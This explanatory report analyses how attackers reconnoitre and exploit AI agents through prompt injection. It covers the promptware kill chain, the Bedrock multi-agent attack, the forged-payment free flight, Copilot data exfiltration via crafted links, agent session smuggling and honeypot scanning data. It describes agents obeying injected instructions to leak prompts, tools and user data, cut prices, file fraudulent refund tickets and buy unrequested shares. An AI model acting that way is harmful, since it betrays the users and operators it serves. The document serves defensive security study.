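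The chatbot turned customers' requests into database commands, ran them and replied with the results. To write the commands, the model needed a description of the database, which had one table of products and one of customer accounts. The attacker posed as a customer and sent a single message meant to work without knowledge of the application's design. It combined a jailbreak with general questions unrelated to shopping.

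In response, the model set aside its restrictions, worked out what kind of application it was serving, and listed the valuable things it could access. It then listed ways to exploit them, chose one, and wrote the database command to carry it out. The command cut the price of every product by 10%.

This attack took only one turn, but it was still a chain because the later steps built on the model's earlier answers. A single-turn evaluation that included the message would have covered the whole attack. The model also wrote its findings and the command in the same output, before the application ran anything, so a monitor that read this output could have caught the attack in time.

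The reconnaissance wasn't very accurate. The model said the sensitive information it could reach included credit card numbers, private messages and medical records, but the database contained none of these. It was right that it could change prices, but its input already included the developers' description of the product table. An attacker who skipped the questions and demanded a discount after the jailbreak might have got the same command. Cohen and colleagues didn't try this, and they present one successful run with no success rate. They established that an injected prompt can get a model to do reconnaissance, but it is still unknown whether the attack needed it.

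The researchers anticipate the objection that a real shop wouldn't let its chatbot alter the price table. They reply that they aimed to show a model carrying out an attack in an unfamiliar environment, and that the security of the database is a separate issue. That is a fair defence of the study. For the shop, though, the database's permissions matter most, because with read-only access the model could have found the price table but not changed it.

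The same study describes an attack that used information gathered in advance. The target was an email assistant that drafts a reply, checks the draft for unsafe content and rewrites it if the check fails. Cohen and colleagues assume that the attacker has found out about this cycle, either by taking apart the application's software or by getting the model to leak its prompts. The attacker then sends an email that makes every draft fail the check, so the assistant keeps rewriting and running up costs. Someone who didn't know about the cycle would be unlikely to think of such an email. This attack has no reconnaissance under the promptware definition, because the attacker doesn't use the injected prompt to get information from the model.

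### Problems with the coding

*Invitation Is All You Need* may be a similar case. Schneier and colleagues reported no reconnaissance in it, but the calendar invitation used the exact name of one of the assistant's internal tools. The researchers who wrote the invitation must therefore have learned something about the assistant beforehand, as in the demonstration against Lenovo's chatbot.

Most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by researchers, which makes omissions like this likely. Researchers may use a product for weeks and try many versions of an attack before one works, then publish mainly the one that worked. A reader who classifies the published attack by stage therefore sees a well-targeted prompt but little of the work needed to develop it.

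Schneier and colleagues chose the attacks for their prominence and give no more specific criterion. At least three are Nassi's own work with co-authors. New or alarming demonstrations are more likely to become prominent, so attacks that persisted or spread between users are probably overrepresented. The survey therefore can't show what share of all attacks on AI agents have four stages, or what share involve reconnaissance.

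The paper also cites some real losses, which don't fit the stages neatly. In early 2025 someone stole about $105,000 in cryptocurrency through AiXBT, an AI trading agent, after getting into the dashboard that controlled it. Any research for that break-in would have come before the first malicious prompt. In November 2024 another agent, Freysa, lost $47,000 on the 482nd attempt in a public challenge to talk it into handing over its funds. If the winner studied the 481 failures, most people would call that reconnaissance, but the promptware kill chain has no place for it.

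An attack can also easily be credited with several stages. In many of the attacks that the January version tabulates, the jailbreak is little more than an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, contained in the same text as the injection. If that text sits in an inbox or a calendar where an assistant may come across it, it counts as persistent too. One planted message can therefore count as three stages before it does any harm.

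The stages can also occur out of order. AgentFlayer, another demonstration, used a malicious support ticket that a developer's coding agent would later read. In the January version's account, the ticket persists in the company's system and its text enters the model's input only when the developer asks for a summary, so persistence comes before initial access.

An attack with four stages may thus involve only one action by the attacker and one message to the agent, so single-turn tests would not necessarily miss all 22 of the longer attacks in the table. Schneier and colleagues also don't mention a second person who coded the attacks independently, so it is unclear whether another reader would have divided them in the same way.

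Schneier and colleagues answer the charge that their stages are too rigid by describing the framework as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They don't claim to cover every attack or to draw sharp boundaries, and they accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. That is enough for planning defences, but the objection still applies to the statistics, because counting stages requires deciding where each one ends.

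### Defences against reconnaissance

The February version rates 21 classes of defence by the stages they act on. It credits none with acting on reconnaissance, and Schneier and colleagues note that the stage lacks mitigations. In their essay three days later, they nevertheless advise defenders to constrain reconnaissance.

Some of the 21 defences would probably help against reconnaissance. One gives an agent only the tools it needs for the current part of its task, so an attacker can discover fewer tools through an injected prompt. Another puts a trusted model between the agent and the user's data and passes on only what the task requires. Schneier and colleagues list the first as a defence against lateral movement and the second as a defence against harmful actions. In the shop example, a model with access to only the product table couldn't have described the customer accounts. The reconnaissance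 column is probably empty because researchers haven't designed defences specifically for that stage. Since both measures also limit what an attacker can do, the gap may not be serious.

### Critics and later reviews

*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, an article by Kodem, a security company that sells products in this area, calls the paper an important course correction. It also argues that the paper relies too much on the comparison with malware and doesn't specify the architectural controls that prevent harm. The complaint about controls applies better to the January version, since the February one covers isolation, sandboxing and restricted access to tools. The complaint about malware is stronger, at least for reconnaissance, because the comparison directs attention to what the malicious text does after it gets in and away from the person who wrote it.

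Narayan and colleagues have since extended the promptware kill chain with two stages before the injection, reconnaissance and trust building. Four of their five worked scenarios begin with a tool call that they label reconnaissance, compared with one attack in 36 under the original definition. Their definition is too broad, even if the original is too narrow. In one of the four scenarios, the call is a coding agent listing a developer's projects before it has read the malicious text, so the attacker did not cause it.

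*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats reconnaissance as one possible purpose of an injected prompt, often to list the available tools. *SoK: PIAtlas* (October 2026), which classifies the ways to construct an injection, excludes reconnaissance as part of the attack's life cycle.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review published in November 2026, collected 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources, with a cut-off in July 2026. Two people coded the sources independently. On the 159 attacks where their codes could be compared, they chose the same main class 79% of the time, for a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on what counted as a separate attack. Of 367 candidate attacks, only 164 appeared on both coders' lists, and the team had to settle the rest afterwards. If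 two coders with shared rules can differ that much over where one attack ends and another begins, the stage counts in the promptware survey could easily be off by several attacks.

The larger review doesn't show how often attackers do reconnaissance, though. Its life cycle starts when the attacker inserts malicious content. Truong-Le and colleagues categorized each attack by features such as the attacker's access and objective, but not by what the attacker knew about the target. They also warn that their counts reflect the literature, not how common the attacks are in practice.

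Of the 34 attacks that poisoned an agent's memory or a database it searches, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted content. A single-turn test, which scores only the agent's first response, would miss those 31 whether or not the attacker had done any reconnaissance.

Better records of real attacks would help more than further coding of demonstrations. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents. They note that the academic literature is extensive but there are relatively few documented incidents from real operations, partly because attackers still prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.

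They propose that incident reports include the agent's trajectory, including its messages, tool calls, and memory reads and writes. Such a report would reveal reconnaissance from inside. It would miss questions the attacker had asked the agent in earlier conversations unless investigators looked for them, and by then the logs might be gone. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep such logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short when an attacker builds up a compromise gradually.

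## Demonstrated attacks that began with reconnaissance

Red teams, researchers who attack a system to test it, can describe their reconnaissance step by step, whereas victims of real attacks usually can't describe the attacker's. Since 2025, several security companies have published such accounts of attacks on AI agents. These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and they choose which successes to publish. Still, the accounts are detailed enough for readers to check what the attacker learned at each stage and whether the next stage used it.

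### A team of agents on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building applications on language models, lets several agents share a task. A supervisor agent splits the user's request among specialised agents called collaborators and combines their answers. Developers can also add a router, which sends simple requests straight to a collaborator and complicated ones to the supervisor.

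*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, published in April 2026, describes a four-stage attack on a team of AI agents. It comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers attacked their own copy of an Amazon workshop's demo application, in which a supervisor agent directs three collaborator agents that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak load. They acted as an ordinary user with access to the chat window. Every agent ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts from Amazon's Bedrock platform. The researchers did not turn on the pre-processing step that classifies users' requests before the agents see them, or the guardrails that filter inputs and outputs.

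In the first stage, the attacker found out whether the application had a router, because that determines the path a message takes. The researchers wrote a message that would get a different reply in each case. It worked because it referred to details that appear in only one of the two default prompts, the router's or the supervisor's. They must have studied those prompts beforehand, although the four stages don't include that reconnaissance. The message might have failed if a developer had rewritten the prompts.

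In the second stage, the researchers tried to discover the collaborators. Bedrock's default prompt includes an instruction that the supervisor not disclose its tools or the other agents. The researchers asked the supervisor to describe in general terms what each collaborator could do, and it did so without naming any of them. The request didn't fit any single collaborator's job, so a router would also send it to the supervisor.

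The attacker then used these descriptions to deliver instructions to a chosen collaborator. Without a router, the message identified the recipient by its job and got the supervisor to pass the text on unchanged. With a router, the message only had to look like a request that collaborator would handle.

For the last stage, exploitation, Unit 42 demonstrated three separate attacks. In the first, the solar panel agent paraphrased its instructions. In the second, the peak load agent described its tools, including their purposes, inputs and outputs. In the third, the solar panel agent opened a support ticket containing a false report of a hardware failure and requests for a refund of 20,000 and for 1,000 free credits. The agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems it couldn't resolve automatically. In its log, the input to the ticket tool was the attacker's text, word for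 word.

The ticket only requests a refund, which somebody would presumably still have to approve, although Unit 42 writes that it "issues a refund". The leaked tool schemas can't have helped with the ticket, because they came from the peak load agent in an application with a router, while the ticket came from the solar panel agent in an application without one. The attacker did use the knowledge that some agent handled solar panels, but a customer of an energy-saving application might have guessed that. Unit 42 nevertheless presents the three attacks as a progression from leaked instructions to leaked tool schemas to misuse of a tool.

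The researchers found no flaw in Bedrock, and its built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped everything they had demonstrated. They don't describe any attempt to reword the messages to get past the guardrail, so it may not stop better disguised ones. Developers also have to switch the guardrail on. They may need to switch on the pre-processing step as well, but Amazon's documentation is inconsistent about this. *PromptConfiguration* lists the step as disabled by default, while *Configure advanced prompts* lists it as enabled.

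### A free flight from a fictional travel agent

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) follows an attack from the first questions to a theft. Amit works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications. The target, a travel agent called Varda, is fictional, and the post does not name a model or give the number of attempts. It is best read as a worked example, much like the booking agent in the earlier sections but with technical details.

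Varda delegates trip research on outside websites to one agent and company document lookups to another. It also has tools on three servers, for flights, payments and email. A normal booking goes from search to payment to ticket. The attacker wants to get a ticket without paying, and first studies four aspects of the system.

| What the attacker studies | What it reveals | How it shapes the attack |
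|---|---|---|
| Varda's rules | Varda may not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record | The attacker has to fake a payment |
| The tools | The booking tool requires a current flight offer and a payment reference | The attacker can't simply skip the payment step |
| Payment results | The form in which the payment tool reports success, including the amount | The fake must have the same form and show the flight's real price |
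| Stored bookings | Flight offers expire after a limited time | The search, the fake and the booking must all happen in one session |

Most of this reconnaissance takes no trickery. The attacker learns the rules by asking about the company's procedures and noting how Varda words its refusals. Akamai had earlier reported that public assistants often leak such context even while blocking direct requests for sensitive data. To see what a successful payment looks like, the attacker makes one genuine test booking and asks Varda for the tool's output.

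The attacker then searches for a flight, which costs $602.24, and plants a false payment record in the conversation and a false reply in which Varda appears to accept it. When asked for the ticket, Varda finds what looks like an approved payment in its own history, concludes that the rule is satisfied and calls the booking tool. Ye and colleagues measured this kind of confusion about roles.

Amit adds that a web page could carry the false record instead, if the trip research agent happened to read it. That would be harder to arrange because, according to the post, the amount has to match a live offer.

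### Checking the payment on the server

The attack succeeded because the flights server accepted any payment reference in the right format. Its designers had assumed that Varda would check the payment, so only a sentence in the system prompt enforced the rule. Amit mainly recommends that the flights server look up the reference in the payments database before it issues a ticket. A thorough check would also confirm that the payment came from this customer, covered the full price and hadn't already been used for another booking.

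With that check in place, reconnaissance wouldn't help an attacker get a free flight, even if it revealed all of Varda's rules, tools and payment records. Everything in the table helps the attacker persuade a language model that a payment took place. The server would instead consult a database, which the attacker can't alter by writing convincing text in a chat.

Each check covers only one action, though. Varda's rule against giving a refund before a cancellation is confirmed also exists only in the system prompt, so the payments server would need its own check to enforce it.

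The check must also rely on facts that the agent can't change. In Tenable's test of an AI travel agent, the attacker set the price of a trip to $0. Comparing the payment with the price on record would not have caught this, because a $0 payment would have matched. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to the fields it needs. For example, a travel agent may need to change a customer's travel dates, but it doesn't need to change the price.

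Some rules depend on facts that no database holds, such as whether a customer's hardware has really failed. Unit 42 advises developers to check every tool's inputs for format, type and permitted values, but the solar panel agent's fraudulent ticket might well have passed, since it was an ordinary ticket apart from its false claim. A person probably has to approve refunds in such cases, and Amit likewise recommends human confirmation, outside the agent's own logic, for high-value actions.

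Another approach is to catch the attacker during reconnaissance. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which someone asks a company's public support chatbot about its abilities, planning to extract customer data later. In the scenario, Microsoft Defender detects the probing and blocks any tool calls that directly result from it. Microsoft is illustrating its own product here, and gives no detection or false alarm rates. It also doesn't say what happens if the attacker returns the next day under another name. A payment check would work just as well then, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker.

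### An undocumented feature in Copilot

*CoSnitch* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes reconnaissance on a real product, the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. A web link to Copilot can fill the text box with a question, but the user still has to press Enter. The researchers wanted the question to run automatically. When they asked Copilot how to do this, it replied that it was impossible and explained why.

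The researchers turned each explanation into a follow-up question, and the answers gradually described how Copilot handles links. While refusing again, Copilot mentioned an undocumented link setting that had once made questions run automatically, along with protections that it said had disabled the setting. In one quick test, the researchers built a link with that setting and it worked, showing that Copilot was right about the setting but wrong about the protections.

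If a victim clicked on such a link, Copilot would follow the attacker's instructions, with access to any email, files and calendars the victim had connected. In Varonis's tests, Copilot found an email containing a password and could send what it had retrieved to an outside server. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft rated the problem's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it.

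This was reconnaissance before access, because the researchers questioned Copilot themselves before any victim had received a link. A victim's employer would have had no record of the questions, and only Microsoft could have noticed them. The information was also more necessary to the attack than anything in the Bedrock study. An attacker can guess that an energy company's application has an agent for solar panels, but is much less likely to guess an undocumented setting. Someone might also have found the setting by reverse-engineering Copilot's web page.

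### Reports from inside a compromised agent

An attacker who can't converse with an agent may still be able to send it something to read. Zenity Labs demonstrated this in 2025 as part of *AgentFlayer*, a name it also gave to the support-ticket attack in the promptware review. Microsoft had released a video about a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, the tool that Tenable also used. Zenity built a simplified replica of the agent, which read every email sent to a public inbox and forwarded each request to the right employee.

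The researchers emailed this inbox requests that concealed their purpose, in two rounds that required no clicks from anyone at the fictional company. In the first, injected instructions made the agent reply with the names of the documents it consulted and then with a list of its tools. In the second, described in a Zenity Labs follow-up, the researchers asked for one document by name and received the whole file. Another email told the agent how to use its tool for fetching customer records, and the agent sent back dozens of them.

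Here the attacker used the results of the reconnaissance, since the later emails included the names that the earlier ones had obtained. But the attacker may not have needed those names. An agent that will email a stranger a list of its documents might also send a document without being given its exact file name. Zenity doesn't report trying the later emails without the names.

Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025, two months after Zenity reported the problem, and paid it $8,000. The original emails stopped working. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added classifiers that recognise injections, and warned that attackers could get past them with other wordings. It advises developers to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That would have stopped this attacker, but it doesn't suit a company that wants to hear from new customers.

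#### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) also attacked the consumer version of Copilot through a link. The link contained a prompt that told Copilot to contact the attacker's server and follow the instructions it found there. With each request, Copilot sent the server a piece of information about the user and received its next instruction. The exchange could continue after the user closed the chat. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but the researchers found that it applied only the first time a request was made.

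In the published sequence, the link contained a request for the user's name. The server then requested the time, the user's location, what else Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. Varonis points out that the server could base its requests on earlier answers. If an answer showed that the user worked in a certain industry, for example, the server could request more sensitive details about that.

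The published sequence is an attack chain because Copilot had to complete each step to receive the next instruction. It doesn't fit the definition of reconnaissance, because the server's questions were fixed in advance and didn't depend on earlier answers, such as the user's location. The information was what the attacker wanted to steal. Varonis describes a server that chooses its questions according to the answers, and the same attack with such a server would include reconnaissance from inside. Varonis demonstrated only the channel through which that could happen. Schneier and colleagues also recorded no reconnaissance in the attack.

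The researchers' own testing of Copilot is a better example of reconnaissance. They found where the safeguard's protection ended and designed the attack around that gap. Because this finding applied to the product rather than to a particular victim, an attacker could have used it against every user until Microsoft closed the gap.

Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* found no reports of anyone exploiting it. A Microsoft spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* that the company had protected against the scenario and was adding measures against similar techniques.

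Similar techniques kept working after the Reprompt patch. Varonis had already reported CoSnitch, which starts from the same kind of link, but that flaw stayed open for another seven months. Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but in June 2026 Varonis announced SearchLeak, a related attack on that version.

#### Agent session smuggling

Agents increasingly consult other agents, including ones that belong to other organisations. In October 2025, Unit 42 described how a malicious agent could exploit these exchanges, a technique it called agent session smuggling. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that managed a user's investments and could buy shares, and a research assistant that supplied market news but that the attacker secretly controlled. The two communicated through Agent2Agent, an open standard that lets agents hold a conversation over many messages.

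In one demonstration, the user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify what the user wanted. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually gave away its instructions, its tools and their schemas, and the user's earlier conversation. Its log contains seventeen entries between the request and the final answer, but the user of an ordinary chat window would have seen only the final answer.

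In another demonstration, the research assistant supplied the news but added extra requirements. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares the user had never asked for.

Unit 42 ran these demonstrations separately, although together they look like reconnaissance followed by misuse of what the attacker learned. They show that each step is possible, but the connection between them is an assumption. The share purchase assumes that the attacker already knows the financial assistant's tools, and Unit 42 says this knowledge could have come from the other demonstration or from public information. If the tools are public, the attacker can go straight to the purchase.

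No patch followed, because Unit 42 found no flaw in Agent2Agent. The technique exploits one agent's trust in another, and the researchers had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. They recommend several defences without reporting tests of them:

- The software around the agent should pause before a sensitive action and ask the user through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification.
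- The agent should compare incoming requests with the user's original task and end the session if they drift too far from it.
- Agents should prove their identity with signed credentials before they cooperate.
- The user should be able to see what the agent is doing while it works.

The confirmation step would very likely have stopped the share purchase, as long as the user read the notification. Like the payment check, it works regardless of what the attacker knows. It would not have prevented the conversation from leaking, because answering a question isn't usually treated as a sensitive action. Comparing requests with the original task might have helped prevent the leak, but a question about the user's investments is not obviously out of place in a conversation about market news. Signed credentials would keep impostors out, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they can't prevent an attacker from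 subverting an agent that others already trust.

### How much one success can prove

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent guide for Microsoft administrators, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's sobering. Both reactions are reasonable. A successful demonstration on a working system proves that a path to the attacker's goal existed under the stated conditions, and developers of similar systems should close that path without waiting for statistics. Microsoft closed the paths used in Zenity's attack and in Reprompt and CoSnitch. Amit's case is fictional, so it is weaker evidence that such a path exists, although a real system with the same missing payment check would be faulty.

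None of these accounts gives an attack success rate per attempt. Suppose that an attack works 2% of the time and that a team makes 100 independent attempts. The probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87,$$

so the team will probably have a success to publish. Screenshots of that success would look the same if the attack worked every time. The difference matters a great deal to a defender, because an attacker who fails 49 times out of 50 will usually leave many failed attempts in the logs.

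We also can't tell from these accounts whether the attacks would have failed without reconnaissance. Amit claims that generic injections do about as badly as random characters typed into a database form, but gives no figures. Testing this would require a comparison group of attackers who know nothing about the agent beforehand and get the same number of attempts at it. Public demonstrations rarely include one, because a red team that has already broken in has little reason to try again with less information.

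## How deployed AI systems are probed and what they disclose

Since late 2025, several security companies and volunteers have put decoy AI systems, known as honeypots, on the internet and published what they recorded. Honeypots give a better idea than red-team reports of what strangers do when they come across an AI system, because they record whoever turns up, including people who fail or lose interest. Red teams choose their own targets and publish their successes.

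Most of the decoys imitate Ollama or LiteLLM. Ollama runs language models on its owner's computer and has no password by default. LiteLLM forwards requests from a company's applications to commercial models such as GPT and Claude, using access keys it stores for the company. Both programs belong on a private network. If someone exposes them to the internet by mistake, strangers can use the models at the owner's expense.

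### Harmless questions in bulk

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys (honeypots) between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, starting on 28 December. Requests from these addresses went to more than 70 model endpoints (the points at which software can reach a particular model), covering every major family from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1. The most common message was "hi", and tens of thousands asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the sender used these trivial messages to learn which model was answering without setting off alarms, something researchers have also tried in the laboratory. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported the same question in honeypot logs at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run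 monitoring project.

Zenity Labs ran decoys of Ollama, LiteLLM and two programs for running agents from 22 February to 3 June 2026. It counted about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that only checked whether a server was working or which version it ran. About 31,000 more, from about 1,000 addresses, fetched the list of models that such servers publish. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, asked a model what it was.

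A few scripts can greatly inflate these totals. One address sent exactly 2,619 greetings to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 access keys. If Zenity Labs included these roughly 44,000 greetings in its total of 60,000, as seems likely, two of the 235 addresses sent nearly three quarters of that total.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, launched in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests were attempts to find out what was on the servers, for example by reading model lists. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

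### What the scanners wanted

GreyNoise attributes the eleven-day burst to a professional attacker building a list of targets. Together, the two addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 known flaws in other software. The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* went further and treated the scanning as the confirmed incident the field had been waiting for. Stevens interpreted the same kind of traffic as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

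*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives good evidence for Stevens's reading, because it traces some of the scanning to a business. Decoys run by Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. In their account, bots look for exposed servers, a validator tests whether the models work and how good the answers are, and an online marketplace resells access at a discount of 40–60%. The validator usually arrived two to eight hours after public scanning services had found a server.

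A fuller version by Cohen and Fogel gives the validator's internet address. GreyNoise received 30,514 sessions from the same address that winter, although neither report mentions the match. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so the match doesn't prove that the same operator was behind both. But the dates and behaviour also fit, so nearly two fifths of GreyNoise's burst probably came from a reseller looking for models to sell.

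Other intruders wanted the computing power for themselves. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that had used up its paid credits and was sending the work of five AI agents through a decoy. Someone else connected an autonomous hacking agent to a decoy's model and aimed it at a French online shop. In both cases the agents belonged to the intruders, and the owner of an exposed server would have supplied only the model.

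Some scanners look for access keys. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reports 52 requests for AI tools' settings and credential files, all sent from one address in about a month. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports similar requests in two weeks of logs from a small web host. The host ran no AI software, so the senders can't have chosen it for its agents. They also requested cloud providers' credential files, and seem to have added AI tools to an existing list of files to look for.

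Some of the traffic is research. GreyNoise recorded a second, smaller campaign that tried to make servers contact an outside address, and attributed it to researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* examined GreyNoise's findings and considered that campaign more likely than the eleven-day burst to be the work of real attackers. Two specialist companies disagreed about which campaign was hostile, so the requests alone evidently aren't enough to tell research from an attack. Nine of the ten busiest addresses in Zenity Labs' own data were already on reputation lists, but that isn't decisive either, because scanning for any reason can put an address on them.

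### Tool servers, where discovery led to misuse

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server holds tools and sends their names, descriptions and inputs to any program that requests them, because an agent needs this information to use the tools. The protocol doesn't require a password. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, which together listed 81,908 tools, data sources and prompt templates. About 90 of the services had a tool clearly meant to run commands on the machine.

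Censys, which sells data about the internet, compiled this by connecting to each service and requesting its lists, without using any of the tools. An attacker's first step looks the same. Some of the services were probably decoys, or honeypots. One was labelled as a company's production server and displayed many apparent access keys, none of which Censys thought were genuine. Surveys of exposed servers therefore include honeypots, which in turn record the researchers' scans.

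In autumn 2025, scanners found GreyNoise's decoy MCP servers within days, but no attack specific to MCP followed. A decoy MCP server that ran from May to July 2026 did draw such attacks, according to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, an aggregator's summary of another team's experiment. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 used the protocol, and 24 went on to exploit the server. The 24 ran 628 commands, read files and looked up stored secrets. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run language models.

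About 4% of the sources that used the protocol went on to attack. The other 96% may have been researchers, scanners whose operators never came back, or attackers who recognised a decoy. A company that treated every such connection as the start of a break-in would usually be wrong, but ignoring them all would have missed the 24 sources that did attack.

One botnet has automated the whole sequence. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes malware that began spreading widely in July 2026 and collects credentials from AI services. According to Datadog Security Labs, the botnet requests an MCP server's list of tools, sorts them and calls any that look dangerous, especially those that run commands.

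This attack chain includes real reconnaissance, since the list of tools determines the botnet's next step, but it doesn't target an AI agent. The botnet calls the tools directly, much as it would use an unprotected database, without having to manipulate a language model. Monitoring an agent's trajectory wouldn't reveal the attack, because no agent takes part in it. A password on the server would stop the attack at its first step.

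### The nearest thing to reconnaissance on an agent

In *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the cloud security company Wiz describes running decoys of several programs for building agents. Some attackers injected instructions that would make an agent with a tool for running commands contact their server. They couldn't see the agent's reply, but they learned from the contact that the tool existed and that the agent would obey. They then sent further commands, and the successful sessions ended with cryptocurrency-mining software on the decoy.

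The first step was reconnaissance from inside, since the agent's own action revealed a fact about its tools and the attacker waited for the result. It revealed only that one fact, and Wiz's account gives no sign that the attackers then tailored anything to a particular agent. Wiz didn't capture the prompts but inferred them from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published examples of injection. It gives no count of the attempts.

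Wiz saw another kind of reconnaissance on its LiteLLM decoys. Attackers who already controlled the gateway through its default key asked which model it served. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the stored keys, use up the owner's quota or leave. If so, the answer shaped a later step by indicating how valuable their access was.

Intruders sometimes take an interest in an agent after breaking in. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building agents, and reports that one attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

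Of these observations, only the yes-or-no test that Wiz describes shows an attacker studying an agent's users, tools or prompts and then using the results to manipulate it. Most of the observations show only attackers choosing targets, which also counts as reconnaissance in the 2011 kill chain.

Zenity Labs lists requests for the system prompt among the messages defenders should watch for, and Cohen and Fogel mention attempts to extract system prompts. Neither gives a number for these requests, even though they would be the most relevant to attacks on agents.

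The decoys might also have missed such reconnaissance even if it were common. A bare model server has no customers, no refund policy and often no system prompt, so an attacker has little to study. Many of the real servers that scanners find are just as bare, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that about a third of exposed Ollama hosts are on telecom and home networks. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that spreading decoys over many regions and cloud providers helps separate broad scanning from targeted activity. But someone who wants a free flight from a particular airline will talk to the agent on that airline's website. The airline will have the only log of that conversation, because decoys elsewhere can't record it.

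### Akamai's survey of website assistants

In a survey published in June 2026, Akamai measured what an attacker could learn from AI assistants by asking them simple questions. It tested the assistants on more than 170 websites drawn from a list of the 500,000 most popular domains. Outside vendors had supplied these assistants, and Akamai expected the vendors to have better safeguards than companies that build their own. It asked each question in a single message, with no injection and no attempt to win the assistant's trust.

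In these results, a "success" often means only that the assistant answered. For example, a reply that the assistant had no tools counted as a success for the question about tools.

| Question | Answered | Of the answers, how many said yes | Said yes, out of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can you do? | 85% | Not a yes-or-no question | – |
| What are you not allowed to do? | 40% | Not a yes-or-no question | – |
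| Can you search documents or a knowledge base? | 54% | All | 54% |
| Can outside systems, such as support tickets, feed into your platform? | 56% | 37% | About 21% |
| Can you act through tools or connected systems? | 45% | 24% | About 11% |
| Do you have access to private or confidential data? | 73% | None | 0% |

The questions are paraphrased, and the last column is the product of the two before it. Akamai asked only some of the assistants about outside systems and confidential data, and it doesn't say how many.

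Only about 11% of the assistants reported having any tools, so the 45% figure for tools is less alarming than it sounds. Akamai also asked a smaller group to list their tools, and half produced a list or something like one. The gap between 11% and 50% could mean that Akamai had picked assistants likely to have tools. It could also come from the wording, since asking for a list assumes the assistant has tools, and language models tend to produce answers that fit such assumptions.

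Akamai did not systematically check the answers against the real systems, and an assistant may claim an ability it lacks or deny one it has. In some cases that Akamai's staff reviewed by hand, an assistant denied having access to confidential data but likely had it, judging by the tasks it said it could perform.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound, reasoning that a patient attacker would get more answers. They are probably a lower bound on the number of answers, but not necessarily on the amount of accurate information. Pressing an assistant for details can also produce more made-up ones, such as Copilot's false assurance to Varonis's researchers about its link protections.

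Much of what the assistants disclosed was also easy to guess. The boundaries they described included sensitive data, internal systems, and legal and financial advice, which almost any company's assistant would refuse to discuss. An attacker learns no more from a shop assistant's offer to track an order than from the shop's home page. The admissions about knowledge bases and outside systems are more useful because they suggest that text planted in a support ticket might eventually reach the model. An attacker would still have to find out whether it does.

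The survey therefore shows that many public assistants will answer questions an attacker might ask, but not whether attackers ask them or whether the answers make an attack more likely to work.

### Should assistants disclose less?

Akamai regards these answers as a weakness because, although each is harmless alone, together they give an attacker a map of the application. It also argues that assistants often share more than the user's request calls for. Akamai wants companies to detect the probing before an attack begins, and sells a product meant to do this. NVIDIA also treats disclosure as a risk and advises limiting what an application reveals.

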